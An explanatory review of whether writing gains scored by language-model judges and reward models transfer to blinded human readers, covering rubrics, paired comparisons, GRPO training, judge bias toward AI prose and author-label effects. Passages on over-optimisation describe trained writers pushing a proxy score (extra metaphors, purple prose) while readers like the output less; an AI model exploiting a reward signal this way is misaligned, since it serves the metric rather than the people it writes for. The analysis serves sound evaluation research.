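# Whether writing gains measured by language-model judges transfer to blinded human readers

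## What does it mean for a writing gain to transfer from a model judge to human readers?

Developers now use language models to grade prose, both to rank other models on public leaderboards and to provide the reward when training them to write. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with such grades as the reward. In a judge-scored ranking of sixteen models, the original version came eleventh and the trained version came fourth, well ahead of Qwen3.5-27B, which is three times its size. Two readers who did not know which model had written each text preferred the trained model and the larger one about equally often, at 51.2% to 48.8%.

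A writing gain transfers to the extent that readers like these also find the improvement a judge measured. Some of the improvement transferred here, since the same readers clearly preferred the trained version to the original. How much transferred is harder to say, and depends on what the judge's numbers measure and what question the readers answered.

### Why use a judge at all

A program can check a sum or test a piece of code, but it cannot check whether a story is good, so somebody has to read it. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a collection of story comparisons for testing judges, starts from the difficulty that two writers can answer the same prompt with quite different stories that may both be good.

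Human readers are slow, though. In Rajendhran and colleagues' reader study, which cost $750, two people took about a week to rate 60 texts. Based on the reported settings, the training run generated about 6,400 stories, and each batch had to be scored before the next round of training could start. Using a model judge for the whole run cost about $60. At the readers' pace, the same scoring would have taken about two years.

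The two human readers also disagreed, by an average of 1.13 points on a five-point scale. Model judges are much more consistent. When GPT-5.4 scored 20 stories three times each, less than 3% of the variation in scores came from differences between repeated scores of the same story. That consistency is useful in a training signal, but it isn't evidence that readers would give the same scores.

### Rubric scores, paired choices and reward models

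A model judge is a language model prompted to do one of two things: score a text, or choose the better of two texts.

Scoring usually goes by a rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge marks one by one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the total as a weighted sum:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s₁ is the mark on the first of K criteria and w₁ is that criterion's weight. The POLARIS rubric has sixteen main criteria: six merits, such as voice and narrative arc, which are worth up to 100 points together, and ten faults, such as stock phrasing or contradictions in the plot, which can subtract up to 151. A small bonus and a small penalty cover anything the list leaves out. The rubric describes what a low, middling or high mark means for each merit, and the judge must support every fault mark above zero with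 a short quotation from the story.

Those descriptions affect how closely judge models agree. Rajendhran and colleagues had three models score the same stories and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.64 when the rubric had only labels and 0.81 when it described the score levels. The difference shows that models apply a vague rubric in different ways, but it doesn't measure whether they agree with human readers.

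In a paired comparison, the judge reads two texts written to the same prompt and picks the better one. This avoids having to interpret a score such as 71 out of 100, but the verdict can depend on which text comes first, so researchers show each pair in both orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict in both orders for only 31% of pairs whose rubric scores were less than 30 points apart. Rubric scores and paired comparisons from the same model can also contradict each other. The same judge scored Claude Opus 4.6 above GPT-5.4-mini on the rubric (83.0 against 74.9), but gave Opus 9% of the wins in paired comparisons. A claim that a judge prefers one text or model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the judge was asked.

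A reward model is a different tool. Instead of prompting a general model, researchers train one on recorded preferences until it gives any text a single score. Fein and colleagues used 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum, counting the story with clearly more upvotes as the preferred one. Their model scores each story separately, and training lowers this quantity:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

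The two r's are the scores of the preferred and the rejected story, and σ is a curve that turns the difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred story scores one point higher, σ gives 0.73 and the loss is small (0.31). If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training raises its score relative to the rejected story's. On pairs held back for testing, the best model trained this way picked the more upvoted story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest prompted judge they tried in 2025.

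Some reward models choose between two texts instead of scoring each one, and may write out an analysis before they choose. It is unclear whether this helps. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found that a model that reasons first agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 pairs, while a score-only model of the same size agreed on 54.1%, slightly above chance. In the Reddit data, choosing and scoring were equally accurate, and written reasoning lowered accuracy to 72%. That accuracy was measured against upvotes rather than screenwriters' choices, so neither result refutes the other.

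### From a score to a trained writer

A score from a model judge or a reward model becomes a judge-based reward once a writing model is trained to raise it. Both the POLARIS and the screenwriter projects use a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. In outline:

1. The writing model produces several texts for one prompt.
2. The judge scores each of them.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the text's advantage.
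4. The program adjusts the model so that texts with a positive advantage become more likely and texts with a negative one less likely, with a limit on how much a single step can change. Then it moves on to other prompts.

Suppose four drafts score 40, 50, 55 and 55. The average is 50 and the standard deviation about 6.1, so the advantages are −1.6, 0, 0.8 and 0.8. The model shifts away from whatever the first draft did and towards what the last two did.

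Paired choices need one more step, which is converting them into numbers. Li and colleagues pick one draft from the group at random and compare every other draft with it. Each of the others gets +1 if it wins and −1 if it loses. They take this method from *Writing-Zero* (2025), which trained a reward model solely to compare pairs of texts. *R2-Write* (2026) also uses paired comparison, but against reference texts prepared in advance.

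Because of the subtraction in step 3, adding 20 points to the scores of all four drafts leaves their advantages unchanged. A judge can therefore be far too generous or far too harsh and still train the model well, as long as it puts drafts for the same prompt in the right order and spaces their scores sensibly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) applies this in its instructions for writing a short-story rubric, which require a weak grader to match an expert on advantage but not on absolute score.

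### Win rates, Elo ratings and blinding

The win rate is the share of paired comparisons that one system wins, with a tie counted as half a win. In the POLARIS reader study, the trained model had 14 wins, 13 losses and 13 ties against the larger model, so its win rate was (14 + 6.5)/40, or 51.2%. Li and colleagues don't count ties as half-wins. They report that human annotators preferred their story model to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59.1% of comparisons, with another 15.5% tied. Counting each tie as half a win raises the win rate to 66.9%.

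With many models in play, a leaderboard usually condenses all the paired results into one number per model, the Elo rating. The difference D between two ratings gives the win rate to expect when the two meet:

expected win rate = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A rating difference of zero gives an expected win rate of 50%, 100 points give 64%, and 400 points give 91%. The reward model uses the same curve, σ, on another scale. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Rajendhran and colleagues fix their weakest model at 800. When they fitted the ratings again with only five models in the pool, their trained model dropped from 1658 to 1115, but its lead over Qwen3.5-27B only fell from 164 points to 149.

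With 164 in the formula, the judge's expected win rate is 72%, while the readers' ratings gave 51.2%. That difference is large enough to need explaining, but it can't be attributed to lost transfer alone, because the judge and the readers worked from partly different prompts and the readers rated texts one at a time instead of comparing them.

A blinded reader is a person who evaluates a text without being told its author or the model that produced it. The POLARIS readers saw neither model names nor the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Blinded readers may still guess the source if they have read a lot of machine prose. Similarly, the POLARIS rubric instructs the judge not to guess whether a human or an AI wrote the story. This instruction is weaker than real ignorance, since a judge may respond to the style of machine prose without identifying it as such.

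Readers should also reach their verdict without seeing the judge's. *R2-Write* reports that its judges' evaluations aligned with experts 90.3% of the time, but it counted an evaluation as aligned when the experts agreed with the judge's score and main reasons. People are much more likely to find a verdict reasonable than to reach the same one independently. When Li and colleagues compared prompted judges with choices that screenwriters had made independently, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 60% of the choices and Claude 4 Sonnet matched 62%.

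### Three different claims

"Judges agree with readers" can mean at least three things, and studies that support one of them often get cited for another.

- **Human against AI prose.** Judges and readers give the same answer when asked whether human or machine writing is better.
- **Ranking.** Judges and readers put a set of models in the same order.
- **Training.** When training raises a model's score from the judge, readers come to prefer its writing too. This is transfer in the sense that matters to anyone using a judge as a reward.

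None of these guarantees the others, as an invented example shows. Two teams start from the same model, and each trains it on a different judge. All scores are out of 100.

| | Judge A | Readers, after training on A | Judge B | Readers, after training on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories | 62 | 80 | 88 | 80 |
| Model before training | 70 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Model after training | 78 | 60 | 72 | 45 |

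Judge A ranks the untrained model above human writers, while readers rank them the other way around. Suppose the judge gives 20 points for smooth sentences, which every draft by the model has and many human stories lack. Every draft in a group gets the 20 points, so the bonus disappears when the training program subtracts the group's average score. The remaining differences in score come from other qualities the judge rewards, such as an ending that follows from the plot. Readers value those qualities too, so training with Judge A still improves the model's stories for them.

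Judge B looks like the better judge because it scores the human stories well above the model's, as readers do. But it also adds a little to the score for each metaphor. This hardly matters in ordinary prose, where metaphors are few and other qualities outweigh them. In training, however, drafts with one more metaphor keep scoring slightly above average, and after enough rounds the model writes little but metaphors. The score has gone up by 17 points, but readers like the stories less. This is over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy score so far that the quality it stood for stops rising or falls. The example has some basis in practice, since Rajendhran and colleagues added a penalty for overwrought language after they saw that models trained towards the merits in their rubric wrote purple prose.

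Agreement between a judge and readers on model rankings doesn't settle, in either direction, whether a gain transfers. A crude judge will rank most models on a leaderboard correctly if they differ widely in quality, but comparing drafts by a single model for a single prompt requires much finer distinctions. Fein and colleagues ran a test close to this. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, used their reward model to pick the best and worst, and showed these to 46 crowd workers. The workers chose the story the model rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41%. That preference is real but small for stories at opposite ends of a ranking of 64, and the 57% is well below the 78% the method reached on human-written stories. The best prompted judge reached 73% on the human-written stories but did no better than chance on the generated ones.

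## Do judges and blinded readers agree when they score the same human and AI texts?

They often disagree. When people and judges have scored the same stories, the judges have tended to score the AI stories higher, even when trained readers thought them clearly worse. Exceptions suggest that the result depends on how good the AI writer is, who wrote the human stories, which readers took part and how the researchers prompted the judge.

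### Five-sentence stories, scored by three groups

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, collected very short stories from 60 people and 60 language models. The people were UK residents on Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. The models ranged from a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both groups got the same instructions, which were to write a creative story of at most five sentences, include three given words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and avoid the obvious plot. The study used four sets of words, and 431 stories remained after the team removed those that were too short or too long.

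Two research assistants rated every story. The paper calls them experts, but they were psychology graduate students with some creative-writing experience, so their expertise was between that of lay readers and professional editors. Another 96 people from Prolific rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings per story. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 served as judges. Nobody told the readers who had written each story, but they had to guess whether it was a person or an AI, so they knew the stories might include both.

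The table gives the average creativity rating on a five-point scale and the share of stories whose authorship each group guessed correctly.

| Raters | Human stories | AI stories | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Model judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The experts rated the human stories 1.25 points higher than the AI stories, while lay readers rated the AI stories 1.19 points higher (the averages in the table are rounded) and the judges rated them 1.85 points higher. Ratings for originality, surprise and effectiveness split the same way, so the result doesn't depend on what people take "creative" to mean.

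For the words "petrol, diesel, pump", the human story that the experts rated most creative has the narrator meet Vin Diesel at the gym and ask whether he has any siblings named after petrol. The top AI story describes a rusted fuel pump in an overgrown field, with sunflowers around its base and a robin nesting in the nozzle. Sensible people might prefer either story.

Lay readers guessed authorship correctly about four times in five and still rated the AI stories higher, so they can't mostly have been mistaking machine work for human work. The experts weren't told who wrote each story, but they guessed correctly 94% of the time, and some of their low ratings may reflect a dislike of machine writing as such. They also had far more practice, since each expert read all 431 stories, while a lay reader saw about 14 on average. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories,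 whereas no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones.

In this study, the judges disagreed with two trained readers but leaned the same way as a larger group of untrained readers, only more strongly. The study therefore doesn't show that judges disagree with people in general. A developer who wants to please the general public could read the table as mild support for the judges.

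### When readers see little difference

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, ran a similar comparison with longer stories and much newer models. They drew 100 human stories at random from WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts and stories from a Reddit forum. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words.

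Their 115 readers included professors, students and people with no connection to a university. Each reader saw one random story at a time, rated it from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on eleven dimensions, and stopped whenever they liked. They gave 441 ratings, or about 2.2 per story. The only judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. It scored one dimension per request, so that a high mark for fluency couldn't influence its mark for originality, and the team repeated the whole process three times. Neither the readers nor the judge was told who or what had written each story.

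| Dimension | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
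| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Readers rated the AI stories slightly higher on ten of the eleven dimensions, but only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant at the usual threshold. Neither would remain significant after a strict correction for running eleven tests. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven dimensions, and every difference was significant. On six dimensions, it gave every AI story a perfect 5.

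Tutone and colleagues describe this as a strong bias towards AI text. The direction of the bias is fairly clear, but the table doesn't measure its size well. On average, the judge scored AI stories 0.40 points higher than human stories, while the readers scored them 0.14 higher. On overall creativity, the judge's gap was only 0.10, no bigger than the readers' 0.11, but the judge had given the human stories 4.90, which left almost no room for the AI stories to score higher.

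Part of that crowding at the top may come from the instructions. Readers were told to reserve a 5 for excellence, but the judge's prompt defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality in question. An ordinary competent story can contain clear evidence of originality. The judge also received the stories without their writing prompts, although the definitions of effectiveness and usefulness both include how well a story answers its prompt.

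There are also reasons to doubt the readers' near-tie. The human and AI stories answered different prompts, so one set may have had better premises. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, who could choose to read in Italian. Each AI writer translated its own stories, while Gemini 3 Pro translated all the human ones. Anyone who read a human story in Italian was reading Gemini's wording, which would tend to make the two sets seem more alike.

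Comparing averages also doesn't show whether the judge and the readers liked the same stories. Tutone and colleagues tested this on the human stories with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. These correlations are low partly because each story had only about two reader ratings, which makes the readers' averages too noisy for even a perfect judge to match closely.

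### Earlier results, and why GPT-2 was an easy case

The mismatch between judges and trained readers goes back at least to *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), which used much better human writing. The team reduced each of twelve stories from *The New Yorker*, by writers including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux, to a one-sentence plot. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from every plot, then extended their drafts at the team's request to roughly match the originals' lengths.

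The team asked eight writers and writing teachers how they would assess creativity in fiction, then condensed their 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no questions. It grouped these under fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration, the headings of the Torrance Test, an established test of creative thinking. The questions include whether the ending feels "natural and earned", whether the story avoids clichés, and whether it has a subtext as well as a surface meaning.

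Ten other experts then applied the tests: four creative writing teachers, two literary agents and four writers with master's degrees in fiction or poetry. The experts read the stories in groups of four that shared a plot, in shuffled order and without names, and didn't know that one story in each group was by a human and three were by AI. Three experts assessed each story, which gave 2,016 verdicts in all.

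The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests. Claude's passed 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%. The experts often disagreed on individual tests, where their agreement averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement). They were closer on how many tests a story passed in total, with a correlation of 0.69.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then had the same three models apply the tests as judges, with longer explanations and instructions to reason before answering. On a similar scale, agreement with the majority of the experts was 0.035 for GPT-4, 0.016 for GPT-3.5 and −0.006 for Claude. By a rough calculation from the pass rates, a judge that passed every *New Yorker* story on every test and failed every AI story would have an agreement of about 0.5, even though it ignored all differences among the AI stories. The three models failed to pick up even the very large difference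 between the *New Yorker* and AI stories. They date from 2023, so their failure is weak evidence about current judges.

Chiang and Lee got a much more encouraging result in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, also from 2023. They used 200 prompts from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, each with one story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned on stories from the forum. Three certified English teachers and four language models scored all 400 stories for grammar, cohesiveness, likability and relevance to the prompt, using the same instructions and questions.

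Teachers rated the human stories 3.78 for likability and GPT-2's stories 2.59. ChatGPT scored both lower but also preferred the human stories, at 2.44 to 1.59. So did text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, though only by 3.99 to 3.84. Two weaker judges, T0 and text-curie-001, showed no clear preference.

The teachers and ChatGPT could easily agree about GPT-2's writing because its faults were so plain. The teachers rated its grammar almost as highly as the human writers' (3.56 against 3.76), but its cohesiveness more than a point lower (3.19 against 4.29). A judge doesn't need much literary taste to notice that acceptable sentences don't fit together, and ChatGPT's scores showed an almost identical gap in cohesiveness.

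A gap that wide can also hide a judge's bias. Suppose a judge adds one point to anything that reads like AI prose. If readers rate the human stories 1.5 points higher, the judge still ranks them first, by half a point, and appears to agree with the readers. If a better AI writer narrows the readers' gap to 0.2, the same bias puts the AI ahead by 0.8. GPT-2's prose also lacked the polish of later chat models, so a bias toward that polish would probably not have raised its scores.

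### A judge that rates published fiction highly

Language-model judges sometimes score human prose above AI prose, even when the AI writers are strong. Rajendhran and colleagues paired each of their 180 test prompts with a story from a published anthology and had GPT-5.4 score these human stories on the POLARIS rubric. The human stories averaged 68.7, below GPT-5.4's own stories (72.4) but above those by Claude Opus 4.6 (61.8) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (57.5).

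Whether GPT-5.4 or the human writers scored higher depended on length. When the prompt asked for 1,000 to 4,000 words, GPT-5.4 scored 76.9 and the human writers 68.1. At 8,000 to 12,000 words, GPT-5.4 scored 59.5 and the human writers 71.4. Studies that stop at five sentences or 500 words can't detect such a reversal.

GPT-5.4 was grading its own work, which may have biased its scores, but Gemini 3 Flash also ranked GPT-5.4 first in paired comparisons on 45 of the prompts, with an Elo rating of 1574. The human stories came third at 1464, just behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 1468. Gemini 3 Flash rated its own stories at only 1335, so it would be expected to choose the human story over its own about 68% of the time.

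So a judge can place human fiction near the top, but it's harder to say why these two did, because several conditions changed at once and nobody has changed them one at a time. The rubric describes what different marks mean and subtracts points for ten kinds of fault, some of which the team drew from a comparison of AI stories with human ones. The team therefore designed the rubric partly to tell the two apart, so a good score for the human stories partly confirms that the design worked. The judges were also newer than Llama 3.3, and the human authors were published writers rather than Reddit users or paid volunteers.

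The human stories may have had an advantage too. The team based its training prompts on published stories. If it wrote the test prompts the same way, each prompt was made to fit its human story. Some of the published stories could also have been in a judge's training data.

Most importantly, no readers made this comparison. The blinded readers in the POLARIS study saw only stories by the trained model, its original version and the larger Qwen model, so we don't know whether they would have rated the anthology stories far above GPT-5.4's or below them. The 68.7 is evidence that a judge need not undervalue human writing, but it doesn't show that judges and readers agree.

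### What a constant bias does to training

A bonus that a judge gives to every AI text cancels out in ordinary GRPO, as the earlier example of Judge A showed. So the 1.85-point preference in the 2024 study doesn't prove that those judges would train a model badly. GPT-5.4's high score for published fiction also doesn't make it a good judge to train with.

The bonus stops cancelling once human text enters the group, and POLARIS is an example. Alongside five drafts by the model, Rajendhran and colleagues put one human story into each group and had the same judge score it. The program works out the average and standard deviation from the five drafts alone. It then gives the human story this advantage:

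advantage = α × (score of the human story − average of the drafts) / standard deviation of the drafts

The weight α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps and stays there. Training moves the model towards the human story if the judge scores it above the drafts, but away from it if the judge undervalues human writing. For example, with the 2024 judges' averages of 2.41 for the human story and 4.26 for the drafts, and a standard deviation of 0.64, the human story gets an advantage of about −1.2 when α is 0.4. Training then makes prose like it less likely.

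A similar problem arises if the reward depends on beating a human reference in a paired comparison. A judge with a strong enough preference for AI text would pick every draft over the reference. All the drafts would then earn the same reward, and the model would have nothing to learn from.

Real biases are also unlikely to be constant, because a judge that isn't told who wrote a text can only respond to its features, as Judge B did to metaphors. In the data from Ismayilzada and colleagues, the judges' ratings rose with the number of different words in a story. That number varies from draft to draft, so training would favour drafts with more different words. We can't tell from the average gap between human and AI stories how much of a judge's bias works in this way.

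Scores at the ceiling are a separate problem. Llama 3.3 gave all 100 AI stories in the 2026 study a 5 for creativity. If it did the same for every draft in a training group, no draft would score above the average and the model being trained wouldn't improve, whether or not the judge was fair to human writers.

For training, it would be more useful to know how well a judge's ordering of AI stories matches the readers' ordering, but these studies offer very little evidence on that. Tutone and colleagues couldn't calculate the match for the six dimensions on which their judge gave every AI story the same score. For GPT-2's stories, Chiang and Lee found a rank correlation of 0.22 between text-davinci-003 and the teachers on likability, even though the model had agreed with the teachers that the human stories were more likable.

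## Does the answer depend on which readers are asked and whether the author is hidden?

The answer depends on both. Readers with and without literary training can give opposite verdicts on the same texts, and naming an author shifts people's verdicts even when the name is false. A claim that language-model judges agree with people is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people and what they were told about the author.

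### Trained writers and lay readers on the same excerpts

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon gave both kinds of reader the same material. Tuhin Chakrabarty also led the 2023 study with *New Yorker* stories. The 2025 study took up a question from copyright law, whether a model that has learned from an author's books can produce writing that competes with those books.

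The task was to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Annie Ernaux, in passages of up to 450 words. The 28 human writers came from leading American master's programmes in creative writing (MFAs). They were paid $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. They worked from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the passage's intended content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same material as a prompt.

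The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The team cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the author's own words. It left out the passages it had based the test on.

Readers then compared one human and one AI excerpt without being told where either came from. To judge quality, they picked the better-written excerpt. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and picked the closer imitation. Three of the 28 writers and 19 to 21 lay readers judged each pair, and no writer judged a pair containing their own work. The 516 lay readers were British and American college graduates recruited through Prolific.

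| AI text | Question | Experts: odds ratio | Experts: AI win rate | Lay readers: odds ratio | Lay readers: AI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prompted | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios divide the odds of readers choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of their choosing the human one, so a ratio above 1 favours the AI text. They can make readers' preferences look stronger than they are. If readers pick the AI text in 58% of pairs, its odds are 58/42, or 1.38, the human text's odds are 42/58, or 0.72, and the ratio is 1.9. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the win rates for the fine-tuned model, and reversing this calculation gives the win rates for the prompted models. They describe the experts' odds ratio of 0.13 as an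 eightfold preference for human writing, but the experts chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the AI one.

Experts and lay readers disagreed about the prompted models. Experts thought the human excerpt was better written in 73% of pairs, while lay readers leaned towards the AI, as lay readers did in the 2024 study of five-sentence stories. After fine-tuning, experts preferred the AI excerpts. Their preference was clear for style but much weaker for quality, where the confidence interval runs from about 52% to 63%.

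The two conditions differed in more than fine-tuning. The prompted texts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone and covered 30. Comparing the results author by author removes part of that problem. With both groups of readers pooled, the AI's win rate for quality rose after fine-tuning for 24 of the 30 authors, by a median of 13 points. But each fine-tuned model contributed a single excerpt, so the result rests on 30 pieces of fine-tuned writing. The human writers were also imitating other authors in short pieces, so the study didn't test whether readers would prefer an AI novel to those authors' own novels.

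Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the experts changed their minds because fine-tuning removed machine habits, such as clichés, that experts penalise. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the higher Pangram rated the likelihood that a machine had written a text, the less often experts chose it. This likelihood had far less bearing on lay readers' choices. The analysis supports the explanation only in part, since the three stylistic features it measured account for about a quarter of the link between detectability and the experts' choices.

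As in the 2024 study, the experts may also have rated prose lower because they could tell that a machine had written it, until fine-tuning made this impossible to tell.

Two open quizzes support the lay readers' preference, though neither used a proper sample. More than 86,000 people took a blind quiz that *The New York Times* ran in March 2026, and 54% preferred the AI passages, a figure that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite as independent support. With so many answers, chance error is negligible. But people chose to take the quiz, and those curious about AI prose may judge it differently from other readers. The result also depends on which passages the newspaper selected, and adding more readers would not change that.

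The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran the other quiz, which PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes. He posted eight stories of about 350 words each on his blog, four by AI and four by established authors, and 964 voters rated the AI stories higher on average. These voters were also self-selected, but people who follow a fantasy author's blog are probably closer to the natural audience for fantasy than a general research panel is.

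### What a label changes

Outside experiments, readers usually know or assume something about who wrote a text. Sears and Weisberg (2026), in *Bot or not*, measured the effect of that knowledge. Each of the 1,682 people in their first experiment read one short story and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. Three of the six stories were by a human and three by ChatGPT, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*. The researchers told half of the readers that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who had actually written it.

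The AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and belief in a human author added another 3%, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). If the quality and label effects simply add up, a human story that scores 100 with an AI label would score about 103 with a human label, while an AI story would score 106 with an AI label and 109 with a human one. Accurate labels would therefore reduce the AI story's lead from six points to three. The ranking is consistent with The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), which reports that readers gave the highest ratings to AI stories they believed were human.

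Crossing the labels gives every reader a claim about who wrote the story, assigned independently of the true author, whereas blinding hides the author. Both sets of stories carry each label equally often, so a fixed bonus for the "human" label raises both averages by the same amount and doesn't affect the difference between them. The researchers can therefore measure the effects of the text and the label in one experiment, which blinding alone doesn't allow.

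The drawback of labels is that every reader thinks about who wrote the story. If an AI label makes people look harder for clichés, it may hurt one story more than another, and the average over both labels might not match the judgment of blinded readers.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, compared judgments made with no author labels, true labels and false labels, so their data show how much blind and labelled judgments differ. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one dull anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in each of the same styles, including Cockney and sonnet.

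The 556 human participants each saw five pairs under a single condition and chose the passage that better matched the named style. Thirteen language models did the same task under all three conditions. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's passage.

| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind) | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Label effect (reversed minus true) | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

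Averaging the true and reversed conditions gives 54.7% for people, almost exactly their blind figure, and about 47% for models, slightly below theirs. A crossed design would therefore have come close to the blind result on this material. This makes it reasonable to treat Sears and Weisberg's averages as approximate blind preferences, although nobody has checked this for their stories.

The label effect was about two and a half times as large for the models as for people. Without labels the models had no overall preference, but with true labels they chose GPT-4's passage less than a third of the time. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the effect was still 25.8 points. So hiding the source matters even more for a model judge than for a person. If a leaderboard's prompt identifies one text as the work of a published author, that label could affect the verdict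 more than the writing does.

The task makes these figures limited evidence of quality, because a reader may find GPT-4's Cockney more Cockney and still think it worse prose. The labels also confused the effect of authorship with that of fame, because one named Queneau and his translator and the other named GPT-4. A reader might defer to a well-known writer without having any view about machines. Haverals and Martin tried other wordings in follow-up tests, but only on the models.

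An AI label also lowered ratings in other studies. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, readers rated ChatGPT's poems and stories lower when they believed a machine had written them, whatever the genre, narrator or emotional tone.

The effect of the text itself is much less stable. Researchers who ran an earlier crossed-label study reported in the Indian magazine Down To Earth that more than 2,000 people generally found human stories more absorbing than ChatGPT's, whatever the label. Sears and Weisberg found the opposite. The direction can also change within a single study. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences*, readers who didn't know the source felt less empathy for ready-made ChatGPT stories than for human ones (3.83 against 4.01).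 They felt more empathy for ChatGPT's stories than for human ones when ChatGPT wrote in response to a story of their own (4.30 against 3.96), but this difference disappeared when readers knew the author.

This instability is a reason to be cautious about results from six stories. About 280 people read each of Sears and Weisberg's six, so each story's average score is precise. But if authorship made no difference, all three AI stories would still outscore all three human ones one time in 20. ChatGPT has also run on many models, and the stories were written before the study first appeared as a preprint, so they provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

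### Readers who want different things

Studies may disagree partly because their readers value different features of a text. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) address findings that seem to contradict each other. For instance, lay readers have preferred AI poems even to Shakespeare's, while critics ranked synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's. The paper explains such differences by treating each reader's preference as a weighted sum of the text's features, like a rubric score, but with weights that vary by reader.

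The sum covers 17 measurable features of a text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, how closely neighbouring sentences connect, and how much the emotional tone varies.

Two readers can agree on every fact about two stories and still prefer different ones, because they weight the stories' features differently. In an invented example with scores from 0 to 1, story X gets 0.9 for readability and 0.3 for thematic development, while story Y gets 0.5 and 0.8. A reader who weights readability at 0.8 and theme at 0.2 gives X 0.78 and Y 0.56 overall. A reader with the opposite weights gives X 0.42 and Y 0.74. Whoever sets the weights in a judge's rubric is therefore also choosing which kind of reader's preferences the judge will reflect.

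To estimate the weights, Marco and colleagues pooled five existing datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a statistical model on pairs of texts that the reader had scored differently. The model predicted the preferred text from the differences in features, and could capture combinations of features that a simple sum misses. They then grouped the readers by which features had been most useful for predicting their choices.

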